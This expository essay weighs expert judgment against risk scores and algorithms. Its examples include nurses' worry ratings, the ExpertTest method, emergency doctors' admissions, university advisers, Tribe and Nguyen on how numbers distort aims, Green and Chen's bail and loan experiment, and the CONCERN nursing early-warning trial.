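Many hospitals let nurses call for urgent help solely because they are worried about a patient. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the rule is meant for cases where the other clinical markers show no deterioration, though it isn't always clear what counts as worry. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (2015), a systematic review, found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. However, all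 the studies it covered looked back at past cases, so knowing that a patient had collapsed may well have affected whether nurses remembered being worried beforehand.

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on four Mayo Clinic wards record how worried they were about each patient, on a scale from 0 to 4, at the start of each shift and update the rating if it changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, 0.15% of patients had to move to intensive care, compared with 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 (likelihood ratio 17.8) and 5.8% after a rating of 4 (likelihood ratio 40.4).

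Reviewers who didn't know the ratings confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations that nurses had suspected. Nurses with less than a year's experience were right 68% of the time and more experienced nurses 79%, as one would expect if nurses learn from feedback. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that ward nurses observe patients repeatedly and get quick feedback, both of which people need to develop intuition.

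The typhoid problem does arise here. When nurses became more worried during a shift, they called a doctor or other senior clinician more than nine times out of ten, and some of those calls probably led to the transfers that the ratings predicted. The ratings also don't isolate what the nurses noticed at the bedside, because the nurses had also seen the patients' pulse and blood pressure.

*Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage* (Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues, 2026) compared triage nurses' urgency ratings with five standard warning scores in 361,927 visits to an emergency department in Rome. The warning scores add up points for abnormal vital signs. The study measured accuracy as how often a patient who died or went to intensive care within 24 hours was rated more urgent than one who didn't, with ties counting half. The nurses' accuracy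 was 87.2%. The best warning score reached 87.5%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the other four did worse than the nurses. So formulas don't always beat experts, although these formulas were very simple, and a model trained on the patients' full records might have done better.

If nurses know things the records lack, adding their judgment to the recorded data should improve predictions. Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, tested this with 63,285 intensive-care patients in the United States. They estimated concern from how often nurses recorded observations, since a worried nurse checks more often. They scored each model on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching the patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest and penalises false alarms. A standard warning score got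 0.16, the nurses' behaviour alone got 0.19, and the two together got 0.25.

Two things weaken this seemingly clear evidence of added information. The researchers fitted the combined model to the data, whereas the warning score alone was a fixed rule, so part of the gain may come from the fitting. Nurses may also check a patient more often because a doctor told them to.

### How an inaccurate expert can still add information

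A cleaner test has to separate two questions that are easy to run together, namely how accurate the expert is and whether she knows anything that the recorded data lack. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show with a simple model that the answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose the outcome is

Y = X + U + noise,

where X is in the records and U is something that only the expert can observe. An algorithm that has only X can do no better than to predict X. The expert has both but uses them crudely. She notices only whether each is above or below zero, counts it as +1 or −1, and is a little inconsistent from day to day:

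expert's estimate = sign(X) + sign(U) + noise of her own.

In the simulation, X is spread evenly between −2 and 2 and U between −1 and 1, and both kinds of noise have a variance of 1. The algorithm's mean squared error is the variance of U plus the noise in the outcome, or 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. The expert's is twice that, 2.67. Her crude treatment of X and U adds 1/3 for each, and the noise in the outcome and her own inconsistency add 1 each.

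A second expert ignores U altogether and estimates sign(X) plus noise. Her error is also 2.67, because in this example ignoring U adds exactly as much error as treating it crudely. Comparing their accuracy therefore cannot distinguish the two experts, though only the first is worth consulting. Subtracting sign(X) from the first expert's estimate and adding a quarter of the remainder to the algorithm's prediction reduces the error from 1.33 to 1.21, or by about 9%. The first expert can therefore improve the algorithm's predictions, even though overruling the algorithm would make them much worse. Making the same adjustment with the second expert's estimate would only add noise.

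### ExpertTest, step by step

Alur and colleagues' method for telling such experts apart, ExpertTest, starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing. In symbols, with Ŷ for the expert's judgment, the null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that among cases with the same recorded data, the expert's judgment is unrelated to the outcome. If two patients have identical charts and the doctor admits only one of them, that patient should be no more likely than the other to turn out to need it.

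The researcher pairs up cases whose recorded data are identical or nearly so. For each pair she tosses a coin, and if it lands heads she swaps the expert's two judgments. She then counts the mistakes in the altered data, and repeats the tosses and the count perhaps a thousand times. If the expert knew nothing beyond the records, the swaps shouldn't increase the number of mistakes on average. If the real judgments contain fewer mistakes than nearly all the swapped versions, the expert must have been using information the records lack.

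A small example can be done by hand. Suppose a doctor sees ten patients, who form five pairs with identical charts.

| Pair | Doctor admitted | Needed treatment | Mistakes as decided | Mistakes after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Ann | Ann | 0 | 2 |
| Carl and Dina | Carl | Carl | 0 | 2 |
| Eve and Finn | Eve | Eve | 0 | 2 |
| Gus and Hana | Gus | Hana | 2 | 0 |
| Ivan and Jane | both | Ivan | 1 | 1 |

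The doctor made three mistakes. Swapping makes no difference to Ivan and Jane, since she admitted both, so four pairs matter and there are 16 equally likely ways for the coins to fall. One of them (swap only Gus and Hana) leaves a single mistake. Four of them leave three mistakes, including the one where nothing is swapped. A doctor who knew only the charts would therefore do at least this well 5 times in 16, and the example is no evidence of special knowledge. (The published version counts ties as half, which makes it 3 in 16.)

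With yes-or-no judgments, the test is to take the pairs where the doctor admitted only one patient and only one needed it, and count how often she picked the right one. She could easily get three out of four right by luck, but she would get thirty or more out of forty right by luck only about once in 900 tries.

The test can wrongly detect expertise if the paired cases aren't alike. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with an expert who had no private information. When they forced all 500 into pairs, many of the partners differed in their recorded data, and the test wrongly detected expertise every time. In small samples, the test will often miss an expert's private knowledge if that knowledge is modest.

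### Patients with gastrointestinal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

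The doctors were slightly less accurate than the formula. They admitted 86% of patients, though only about 42% of all patients needed admission, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and included 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the doctors.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors had admitted only one patient and only one patient had needed admission. In 42 of those 44, they had admitted the one who needed it. No algorithm could match that using the nine facts alone, because those facts were the same for both patients in each pair.

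One possible explanation is that the score sorts blood pressure and other measurements into broad bands, while doctors see the exact numbers. Alur and colleagues checked this by matching patients on the exact numbers and got a similar result, although no two patients then matched perfectly. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask about things the score omits. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely but aren't among the nine facts. A patient's use of them may also be missing from the hospital's records if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

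Many patients' medication is on file, however, so a model with the whole record might have matched some of what the doctors knew. The result shows only that the doctors knew more than nine facts. Their knowledge also made a visible difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs, partly because they admitted nearly everyone.

The typhoid problem applies here too. A patient who goes home can't have urgent treatment in hospital, and if her bleeding stops by itself, the data will show that she never needed a bed. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist decided on treatment and that they could see which patients came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

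### Advisers at Georgia State University

Many experts have to change outcomes as well as predict them. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted ExpertTest to one such job, advising university students. Their data come from a randomised trial of 1,037 students at Georgia State University. Five specially trained advisers, using software that flagged students at risk, looked after 520 of the students and held 5,269 meetings with them. The other 517 had the university's ordinary advisers. The first group had better grades after four years, and more of them had graduated after six.

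The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgment. Each adviser also had far fewer students than the university's usual 300. The same kind of software evidently wasn't enough by itself, since ten other institutions ran the same programme and none had significant gains. Schechtman and colleagues attribute this partly to trouble keeping advisers and carrying out the plan.

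To examine the advisers' judgment directly, the researchers used the advisers' logs of 20 types of action, such as recommending a timetable or warning a student about slow progress. They paired students with similar records and swapped the advisers' actions between them. Five types of action were related to grades or to staying enrolled in ways that the records didn't explain. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions, or 67%, which is the basis for the estimate that advisers plausibly targeted two in three actions using context the algorithm lacked. The estimate counts every action of those five types, although the researchers didn't find evidence of targeting in each individual case.

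Three of the five were associated with worse results. For instance, students whose adviser told them to correct their timetable tended to get lower grades. The advice may have been bad, or it may have been good advice given to students who were already in trouble.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that no amount of data on records, actions and outcomes can settle whether an action is expertly targeted. An action meets that standard only if it helps the student, the adviser chooses it because of something the algorithm lacks, and that same thing makes the action help more. Suppose that 80% of students who get a degree plan do well, against 60% of similar students who don't. Two different situations could produce identical data. Advisers may be spotting the students who feel lost, and the plan raises those students' chances from 40% to 80% while doing nothing for anyone else. Or the plan may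 be useless, and the students who ask for it are keen ones, 80% of whom would have done well anyway.

Students whose advisers recommended a timetable were more likely to return the next term. This was partly because some students had asked for the advice, and a student who comes in to discuss next term's classes is probably planning to return.

Another weakness of the matching is that it used what the university knew about students when they enrolled, such as school grades, but not their grades since then. An adviser who warned a student because of last term's poor results would seem to be using outside context, even though those results were in the university's database. The statistical evidence is also thin, since all five findings only just passed the usual threshold for significance.

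The advisers' written comments are better evidence that they used information the software couldn't use. One arranged classes close together for a student whose health made walking hard. Another learned that a student was at university only because of pressure from their father, and looked for classes that might interest them. When two students wanted to put off mathematics, an adviser agreed for the one who had thought it through and had a plan, but urged the other to take the course because that student just wanted a break and needed the credits.

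About two-thirds of the reasons advisers gave for asking a student to make an appointment (109 of 166) were low engagement, which mostly meant that the student had missed an appointment or never made one. A university could record that automatically. The other reasons varied widely and included an unstable home, a refund cheque sent to the wrong bank and a plan to transfer elsewhere. Each was too rare to justify its own database column, and an adviser would usually learn of it only by talking to the student.

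Gut feelings can sometimes be recorded too. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a checklist for ruling out serious infection in children that includes the doctor's gut feeling alongside breathlessness, high temperature and, in toddlers, diarrhoea. The checklist catches 97% of serious infections, but a doctor still has to examine the child to have the gut feeling.

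## The case that scores change what a decision is for

The first two camps disagree about who predicts better, but the third camp's objection would hold even if the score were perfect. A hospital wants to keep patients alive and to respect their wishes, and a risk score helps only with the first. The third camp worries that staff who see the score every day will come to give survival more weight than they or the hospital decided to give it. Their predictions would improve at the same time, so an audit of accuracy would not reveal the change.

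### Tribe and the palm print

Laurence Tribe, an assistant professor of law at Harvard, made an early version of this argument in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). He was answering a proposal by Finkelstein and Fairley, a legal scholar and a teacher of statistics, that jurors should use Bayes' theorem to combine statistical evidence with everything else they had heard. In one of their examples, a man is on trial for killing his girlfriend with a knife. The knife has a palm print like his on it, and such prints occur in one case in a thousand. A juror who put the chance that he did it at 25% before hearing about the print should now put it at

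0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.001 × 0.75) = 99.7%.

Tribe pointed out that this calculation takes two things for granted: that the killer would leave a print, and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer may wear gloves, and someone may have framed the defendant. Suppose there is a 10% chance of finding no matching print if he is guilty, and a 10% chance of a frame-up if he is innocent. The answer then falls to

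(0.9 × 0.25) ÷ (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.101 × 0.75) = 75%.

Tribe guessed that Finkelstein and Fairley had overlooked the frame-up because it was awkward to fit into their formula. He called this the dwarfing of soft variables, and described the habit behind it as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist." He concluded that quantifying only some of the evidence could well cause more mistakes than quantifying none of it.

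That is still a point about accuracy, which a better formula could improve. Tribe's next objection is about the aims of a trial. The 99.7% is the probability that the man used the knife to kill, but murder also requires intent, and nobody had a number for that. Tribe expected jurors to keep looking back at "that imposing number on the board" and to think less about what the defendant meant to do and more about whether he was the one who did it. He also thought a trial has purposes besides reaching the right verdict. One is to treat the accused as innocent until he has had his say, which a juror can hardly do after writing down a 60% probability of guilt halfway through.

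Tribe had no experiment to support this, and his best evidence was an oversight in someone else's article. He also conceded that a judge could partly correct the drift from intent by instructing the jury, and that a professional body with enough skill and time might learn to resist the numbers' influence. Judges and nurses who use a score every day are closer to that professional body than to a jury, but few of them have much time.

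### Commensuration and value capture

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric, and analyses it as a form of power. The bail studies contain an example. Angelova and colleagues' measure of misconduct counts a defendant who misses a hearing and one who is arrested again as the same kind of failure. That makes judges easy to compare, but it also builds a judgment about how bad a missed hearing is into the comparison.

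C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, is more interested in how such scales affect the people who use them. He tells of a relative who took a long holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits and wouldn't go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines what happened to the friends in three parts: a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings offer a simpler version, often a number; and that version, adopted unchanged, comes to dominate their reasoning. The definition applies whether or not the person agreed to it.

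Using a simple target isn't always value capture. Someone who wants to feel less clumsy and tired can aim at a daily step count, check after a few months whether it has helped, and drop it if it hasn't. They are still judging the step count by their richer aim. The kind of value capture that matters most for decision aids is what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but use the metric to decide particular cases. A professor may say she cares about truth but judge each of her papers by its citations, so asking about her values wouldn't reveal the problem.

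In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring is so enjoyable in games but so deadening in public institutions and everyday work. He wants people to notice how strongly a scoring system can direct them, without asking them to give up games.

### The argument and its premises

Put together, these writers' argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A decision serves several aims.
2. The decision aid measures only one of them.
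3. The measured aim becomes easier to compare across cases and easier to defend to other people.
4. Its weight in the decision therefore rises, although nobody chose to raise it.

If all four are true, a perfectly accurate score can still make decisions worse.

Most public decisions serve several aims. A court deciding on bail usually must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against his liberty, his chance to prepare a defence and the hardship to his family. The mid-Atlantic bail court is an exception. Its judges' only lawful aim is to limit misconduct, so there is no other aim for a score to crowd out.

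Most risk scores measure a single outcome, as the second premise says, but many aids also recommend an action. A recommendation includes somebody's view of how much risk is worth accepting. Albright could separate the effect of recommendations from that of predictions in Kentucky, because judges there had been receiving risk predictions before the recommendations changed. The predictions stayed the same but the judges' decisions changed, so new information about risk can't explain the shift. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* raises the possibility that recommendations might change the decision-maker's own sense of costs and benefits. In Kentucky the recommendation was for lenient bail, so designers can also use an aid to push people towards an aim that it doesn't measure.

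The third premise has a good explanation. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Nguyen compares the two assessments he gives every student essay. His written comments depend on what the student was trying to do and what the two have discussed. The letter grade leaves all that out, which is why a dean or an employer who has never met either of them can use it. Nguyen argues that crisp values have an advantage both in private reasoning and in public justification. Public justification matters a great deal in court. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score who then commits a crime, anyone can point to the score, but there is no similar number for the job he would have lost in jail. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, suggests that risk tools may lend legitimacy to officials who make such decisions.

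The blogger Stephen Downes replies that data lose their context only when someone aggregates them across many people, and that looking at one person in one setting restores it. He is right that a nurse can write "does not want intensive care again" in the patient's notes, but the note protects that wish only if the person deciding reads it. Nguyen's university database also has a box for notes, and the figures that reach senior staff show little sign of what anyone wrote in it.

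Evidence for the fourth premise is harder to find. Nguyen relies on research by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into the US News rankings of law schools. Before the rankings, some schools concentrated on research and others on social activism or serving their local community. Afterwards, most reorganised around the ranking formula, which depends mainly on new students' grades and test scores and graduates' employment. Most applicants in online discussions also seemed to treat the top-ranked school as simply the best. However, the schools may not have changed their minds, since a fall in the rankings meant fewer donations and applicants. The United Nations' Human Development Index provides slightly better evidence, because no rewards depended on it. Its committee published it with a long report explaining how crude it was. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites,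 governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the list.

None of these cases shows what happens in a single decision when a score is introduced, and in all of them people may simply have learned something from the score that they didn't know. Testing the premise properly means separating what people believe about risk from how much they care about it.

### Green and Chen's experiment

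Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, designed an experiment to do this. They recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 2,140 who passed their checks. Of these, 1,040 dealt with bail and 1,100 with government loans for home improvements. The instructions explained the competing aims. Jailing a defendant prevents missed hearings and new crimes but takes away their liberty. Refusing a loan avoids a default, but such loans exist to help people on low incomes whom banks turn down.

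Each participant read short profiles based on real cases, drawn from a set of 300 defendants or 300 borrowers. Some also saw a computer's estimate of the risk, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, with no advice about what to do. Three-quarters of the participants made decisions on 30 cases each, and the rest only estimated the risk for 40 cases each. Green and Chen separated the two tasks because asking people to estimate risk just before deciding would make them think about risk whether or not they saw a score. They used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed, averaging separately for people who saw the score and people who didn't.

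They then fitted a curve for the chance of a refusal (jail or no loan):

log-odds of refusal = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × (perceived risk × score shown).

If a score changes only what people believe, c and d should both be zero. People would move along the curve as their estimates changed, but the curve would not change. A positive c means people refuse more often at every level of perceived risk, and a positive d means they respond more strongly to increases in perceived risk.

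The curve moved in both settings, but in different ways. The last row of the table is based on where each fitted curve crosses 50%.

| | Bail, no score | Bail, score | Loans, no score | Loans, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Jailed or refused | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Chance of refusal at a perceived risk of 30% | 28% | 22% | 9% | 19% |
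| Chance of refusal at a perceived risk of 60% | 70% | 79% | 36% | 62% |
| Perceived risk at which half are refused | 46% | 45% | 69% | 53% |

In the loan setting, the score made people's estimates of risk much more accurate, mainly by lowering them, which should have led people to approve more loans. Green and Chen's simulations suggest that refusals would have dropped from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only beliefs. Instead, refusals rose slightly, to 23.2%. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is due to people becoming more cautious about any given level of risk.

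The last row gives a rough idea of what this means for people's priorities. Someone who is torn at a risk of 69% acts as if refusing a borrower who would have repaid is 69/31, or about 2.2, times as bad as lending to one who defaults. At 53% the two mistakes count about the same. (Hardly anyone thought an applicant was that risky, so these two figures extend the curves well beyond most of the data.)

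The bail participants who saw a score jailed fewer people overall. They became more lenient with defendants they thought were low-risk and harsher with those they thought were high-risk. This also widened the gap between Black and white defendants by 1.9 points in the simulations.

Participants' stated priorities didn't change in either setting. When asked to divide 100 points among four aims, people deciding on loans gave the likelihood of repayment 39 points if they had seen scores and 41 if they hadn't. In both settings, people who saw scores were less inclined to say that decisions should depend on risk. These results are consistent with application capture, but also with participants' actual aims not having changed.

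### Did their aims change?

The bail result has a simpler explanation than a change in aims. Suppose every participant jails anyone whose risk they put above 45%, with or without a score. Take a defendant whose risk they estimate at 60% on average. Without a score, their estimates vary widely, so perhaps three in ten put him below 45% and release him. A score would tend to pull the estimates together, so that perhaps only two in ten release him. The detention rate for such defendants would then rise from 70% to 80%, about as much as it did in the experiment, although nobody's standard had changed. The table supports this reading, since the cut-off hardly moved (46% to 45%).

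Green and Chen also consider whether the score just makes people more confident in their estimates. They reply that participants didn't report more confidence, and that risk would play a bigger part in the decision either way. Risk would have more effect on the outcome, but people who apply the same standard more consistently haven't changed what the decision is for.

Consistency can't explain the loan result, because there the whole curve moved up, but a change in how participants put numbers on risk might. Only 15% of the borrowers in the sample had defaulted, and people without a score guessed 38.5% on average, so they evidently had little idea how common default is. A participant who finds an applicant slightly worrying might write "40%". After seeing some scores, he learns that such applicants usually get about 20%, and writes that instead. He is as worried as before and makes the same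 decision, yet on Green and Chen's curve he looks like someone who has become less tolerant of risk.

Green and Chen do argue against the idea that the people estimating and the people deciding had different risks in mind. Among applicants whose estimated risk fell when the score appeared, nearly half had a higher refusal rate, and it would be odd if the score had pushed the two groups in opposite directions. But only about 40 people decided on each applicant with the score and 40 without it, so refusal rates would differ by several points through chance alone. An even split is roughly what one would see if the score changed the numbers people wrote down and left the average decision where it was. (The decision-makers did take some notice of the score, since refusals tended to fall more for applicants whose estimates fell more.)

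The profiles also contained almost nothing about the other aims. Participants deciding bail saw the defendant's age, race, sex, alleged offence and record, but not whether he had children or a job to lose. So the experiment measures how strongly people respond to risk, but can't directly show that they neglect other information they can see.

The participants were also amateurs making imaginary decisions. Green and Chen cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to lock up a poor defendant and less likely to lock up a well-off one. The experimenters didn't measure the judges' beliefs about risk, so the judges may have changed their beliefs, their priorities or both. Green and Chen show convincingly that better predictions don't necessarily lead to the decisions one would expect, but their evidence that people's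 aims shifted is suggestive for loans and weak for bail.

### Replies from defenders of scores

People who favour scores can answer that decision-makers should write down their other aims too. Suppose a loan agency decides that a good loan to a low-income household matters twice as much as avoiding a default, and that for other applicants the two matter equally. It should then lend to low-income applicants up to a default risk of 67%, and to others up to 50%. With those cut-offs written down, a manager can see if staff have started to refuse low-income applicants at 53%. Without them, staff could give risk more and more weight for years before anyone notices. The agency would have to record who has a low income. This illustrates a point in *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, a published response to Nguyen's essay, that some sorting of people into categories is necessary.

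Tribe would accept some of this. He says in a footnote that mathematics helped show where the palm-print calculation went wrong, and that he objects only to its formal use at trial. But he thinks that stating a weight can sometimes damage the aim itself. A court that convicts a man at a 95% probability of guilt has announced that it will accept a one-in-twenty chance of punishing an innocent person, and Tribe doubts that a decent legal system should say so. A defender of scores can reply that courts convict some innocent people anyway, and that leaving the risk unstated doesn't help them. Tribe answers that jurors aren't supposed to convict while they recognise a measurable doubt, so stating the number would change the standard as well as describe it. The two sides do disagree about criminal trials, but Tribe's argument has much less force for home-improvement loans, where nobody expects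 certainty.

An explicit rule also doesn't have to turn every aim into a quantity. Instead of adding points to the score of the patient who has refused intensive care, a hospital can adopt a rule that staff must not move a patient there against her wishes, whatever her risk.

Defenders also point out that people neglect aims when they decide without a computer. The less skilled bail judges' reaction to an unrelated homicide shows how easily fear of a bad outcome can make a judge neglect liberty. Scores should be compared with how people actually decide, and on that comparison a score may protect liberty by showing a frightened judge that most defendants are low-risk. In Green and Chen's bail setting, people with a score did jail fewer defendants.

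Lastly, giving risk more weight may be a correction. If people had underweighted risk, or had sensibly relied little on guesses they knew were poor, they should respond more strongly to risk once they have a good estimate. And if a legislature introduces a score because it wants judges to concentrate on risk, it has chosen the extra weight, so the last premise of the argument fails.

### Telling a correction from a distortion

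Accuracy alone can't settle which it is. Green and Chen report that the shift in how people weighed risk raised the accuracy of bail decisions from 57.7% to 60.4% and lowered the accuracy of loan decisions from 75.6% to 70.7%, if the right decision is to refuse exactly those who would go on to default or misbehave. That measure treats a wrongly refused loan and a default as equally bad, which is the point in dispute. By the same measure, approving every loan in the sample would have been right about 85% of the time.

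A standard that people set before they saw any scores would help. An agency could ask its loan officers, or the public body they answer to, how many good loans they would give up to prevent one default. If decisions move closer to that answer once the officers see the scores, the change looks like a correction. Green and Chen's 100-point question is too imprecise for this, because someone who gives repayment 40 points hasn't said at what level of risk she would refuse a loan.

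Researchers could also hold the risk fixed and vary facts that bear on the other aims. For example, only half of the participants might read that a defendant cares for a disabled parent. If that fact changes fewer decisions when participants see a score, and they know the risk equally well without one, the score is crowding the fact out.

A more demanding test would put the number on a different aim. Give one group a score for the risk of default and another group a score for how much the loan would help the household, and give both groups the remaining information in words. People who are correcting a mistake about risk should end up with much the same priorities in both groups. If their priorities follow whichever aim has the score, the format is doing the work. (Experiments on quantification fixation, the tendency to favour whatever is given as a number, come close to this design.)

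Professionals would also need to take part, using real cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presents a method for testing how algorithmic recommendations affect human decisions and applies it to a risk score for bail. If a trial also recorded judges' own estimates of risk, at least for a random sample of cases, researchers could separate the judges' beliefs from their priorities. They could then show the judges the trade-offs their decisions implied with and without the score, and ask which they would defend. A judge who prefers the trade-off she made with the score is using it under her own control, in Nguyen's sense. If that trade-off surprises her and she wants to return to the one she made without the score, the score had displaced her aims.

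## The case for recording more and letting AI read it

The fourth camp agrees that experts know useful things the data lack, but thinks much of this knowledge is missing only because older formulas needed a column for every factor. A language model can instead read notes, such as a Georgia State adviser's note about a refund cheque sent to the wrong bank, or one saying that Meehl's professor has broken his leg. Staff can also record what patients value. If a patient has said that she never wants to go into intensive care again, a model that reads every note can show her remark to a doctor who is considering sending her there.

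If this works, it weakens the best argument for letting experts override formulas. It also makes experts' knowledge easier to check, since a hospital with ten thousand recorded hunches can find out which kinds were useful.

### Getting knowledge into the record

The easiest knowledge to capture is what people have already put into words. Nurses often type comments next to a patient's readings, but *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports that other staff rarely look at them. A model could read all the comments every hour.

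An AI can interview an expert who has written nothing down. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* with 61 professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources. Each worked through a realistic problem from their own field, explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. A language model turned this into a list of "knowledge points", which the participants changed very little. The lists evidently looked right to them, but the study didn't test whether such a list would help anyone do the job better.

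AI can also look for the rule behind an expert's past decisions without asking her anything, but this captures only how she uses facts in the data. When Angelova and colleagues modelled the habits of skilled bail judges, the judges did better than the model, so the model had missed some of what made them good.

Finally, a system can use people's behaviour as a signal. A worried nurse may check a patient more often, and the hospital's computer stores the time of each check even if she can't explain her worry. In the intensive-care records that Wan and colleagues studied, staff recorded blood pressure an average of 35 times for patients who later died or had a cardiac arrest, and 22 times for the others.

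### The CONCERN early-warning system

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) uses how often and when nurses record things about a hospital patient to estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate. Standard warning scores use the readings themselves, which CONCERN ignores.

The version that Rossetti and colleagues described in 2021 used 15 kinds of entry, including a blood-pressure reading, a comment on a reading and a scheduled dose that the nurse withheld. It counted entries at usual and unusual times separately, since a reading at an unusual time is more likely to have been the nurse's own idea. It also searched the nurse's notes for 21 topics, from chest pain to "general concern".

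Some of these signals make sense only to someone who knows the work. For instance, a nurse may keep turning up a patient's oxygen supply to hold his blood oxygen at a normal level. The reading on the chart looks fine even though he is getting worse, so she adds a comment to alert the doctor. How often a nurse records breathing rate is also informative, because it is the one vital sign that nurses measure by hand in patients who aren't on a ventilator, and recording it often takes extra effort.

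In past records, a high-risk CONCERN score predicted trouble 48 hours away about as strongly as high scores on two standard vital-sign systems predicted trouble 6 hours away. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* states, apparently based on this 42-hour gap, that the tool detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods. But the gap compares the strength of evidence at two points in time, so it doesn't mean that CONCERN typically raised the alarm 42 hours before the other systems did.

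The nurse usually already knows that the patient is at risk. CONCERN is meant to show her worry to the rest of the team, which turns her private information into a recorded factor.

### The trial in four hospitals

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of CONCERN on 74 wards and intensive-care units in the north-eastern United States. Nature Medicine published the trial in April 2025. Half of the units, chosen at random, showed staff the CONCERN score as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, updated hourly. The other units carried on as usual. The trial ran for a year in each of two hospital groups and excluded patients who were receiving palliative care or had a do-not-resuscitate order.

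| | Units with CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 36% lower risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 8.6% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher risk |

The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 22% to a 47% reduction. Cardiac arrests and readmissions showed no clear difference. The trial's headline figure for length of stay is an 11.2% reduction, but its averages and its adjusted ratio (0.914) both give 8.6%.

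NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates of 0.55% and 0.95% that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients. But the usual-care group had, by chance, 12 of the 21 intensive-care units, where patients are sicker. The adjusted reduction of 36%, which accounts for time in intensive care, gives a figure closer to one in 300. The analysis of length of stay did not make this adjustment, so the imbalance may explain some of the 15-hour difference.

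The trial's death count also leaves some doubt, because it includes a death only if the patient had no other serious event first. Someone who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there isn't among the 181. By the adjusted figures, the CONCERN units had roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected and 100 more unplanned transfers. Uncounted deaths could explain the whole reduction only if nearly all the extra transferred patients died, which is very unlikely.

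The trial also excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, and the effect of this is harder to assess. A red icon might prompt a doctor to discuss resuscitation sooner. If the patient then declined it before any serious event, the trial would not count him even if he died, which would lower its figures without saving anyone.

Still, the effect is large for a coloured icon, and it probably came from earlier treatment. Peter Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

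The trial can't show that using nurses' behaviour made the difference, because no group of units displayed an ordinary vital-sign score in the same way. Systems based on vital signs and laboratory results have had mixed results, according to NEJM Journal Watch. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), patients with alerts were nearly nine times as likely to die as those without, so the alerts did identify patients at higher risk. But notifying a nurse didn't reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. Perhaps the nurse already knew the patient was at risk, whereas CONCERN gave doctors information that only the nurse had. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* notes that a warning system's benefit may depend on how staff respond as well as on its accuracy.

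### Proposals for other workplaces

Outside hospitals, several proposals from 2026 are more ambitious than CONCERN and much less tested. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a network in which employees' AI assistants store the reasoning behind past decisions and share it with each other. Suppose Alice has trouble with a login system. Her assistant queries Bob's, which finds the reasoning he recorded when he solved the same problem three months ago. She gets his answer, credited to him, without anyone interrupting him. Sundaresan has built a prototype but hasn't measured whether a company would benefit.

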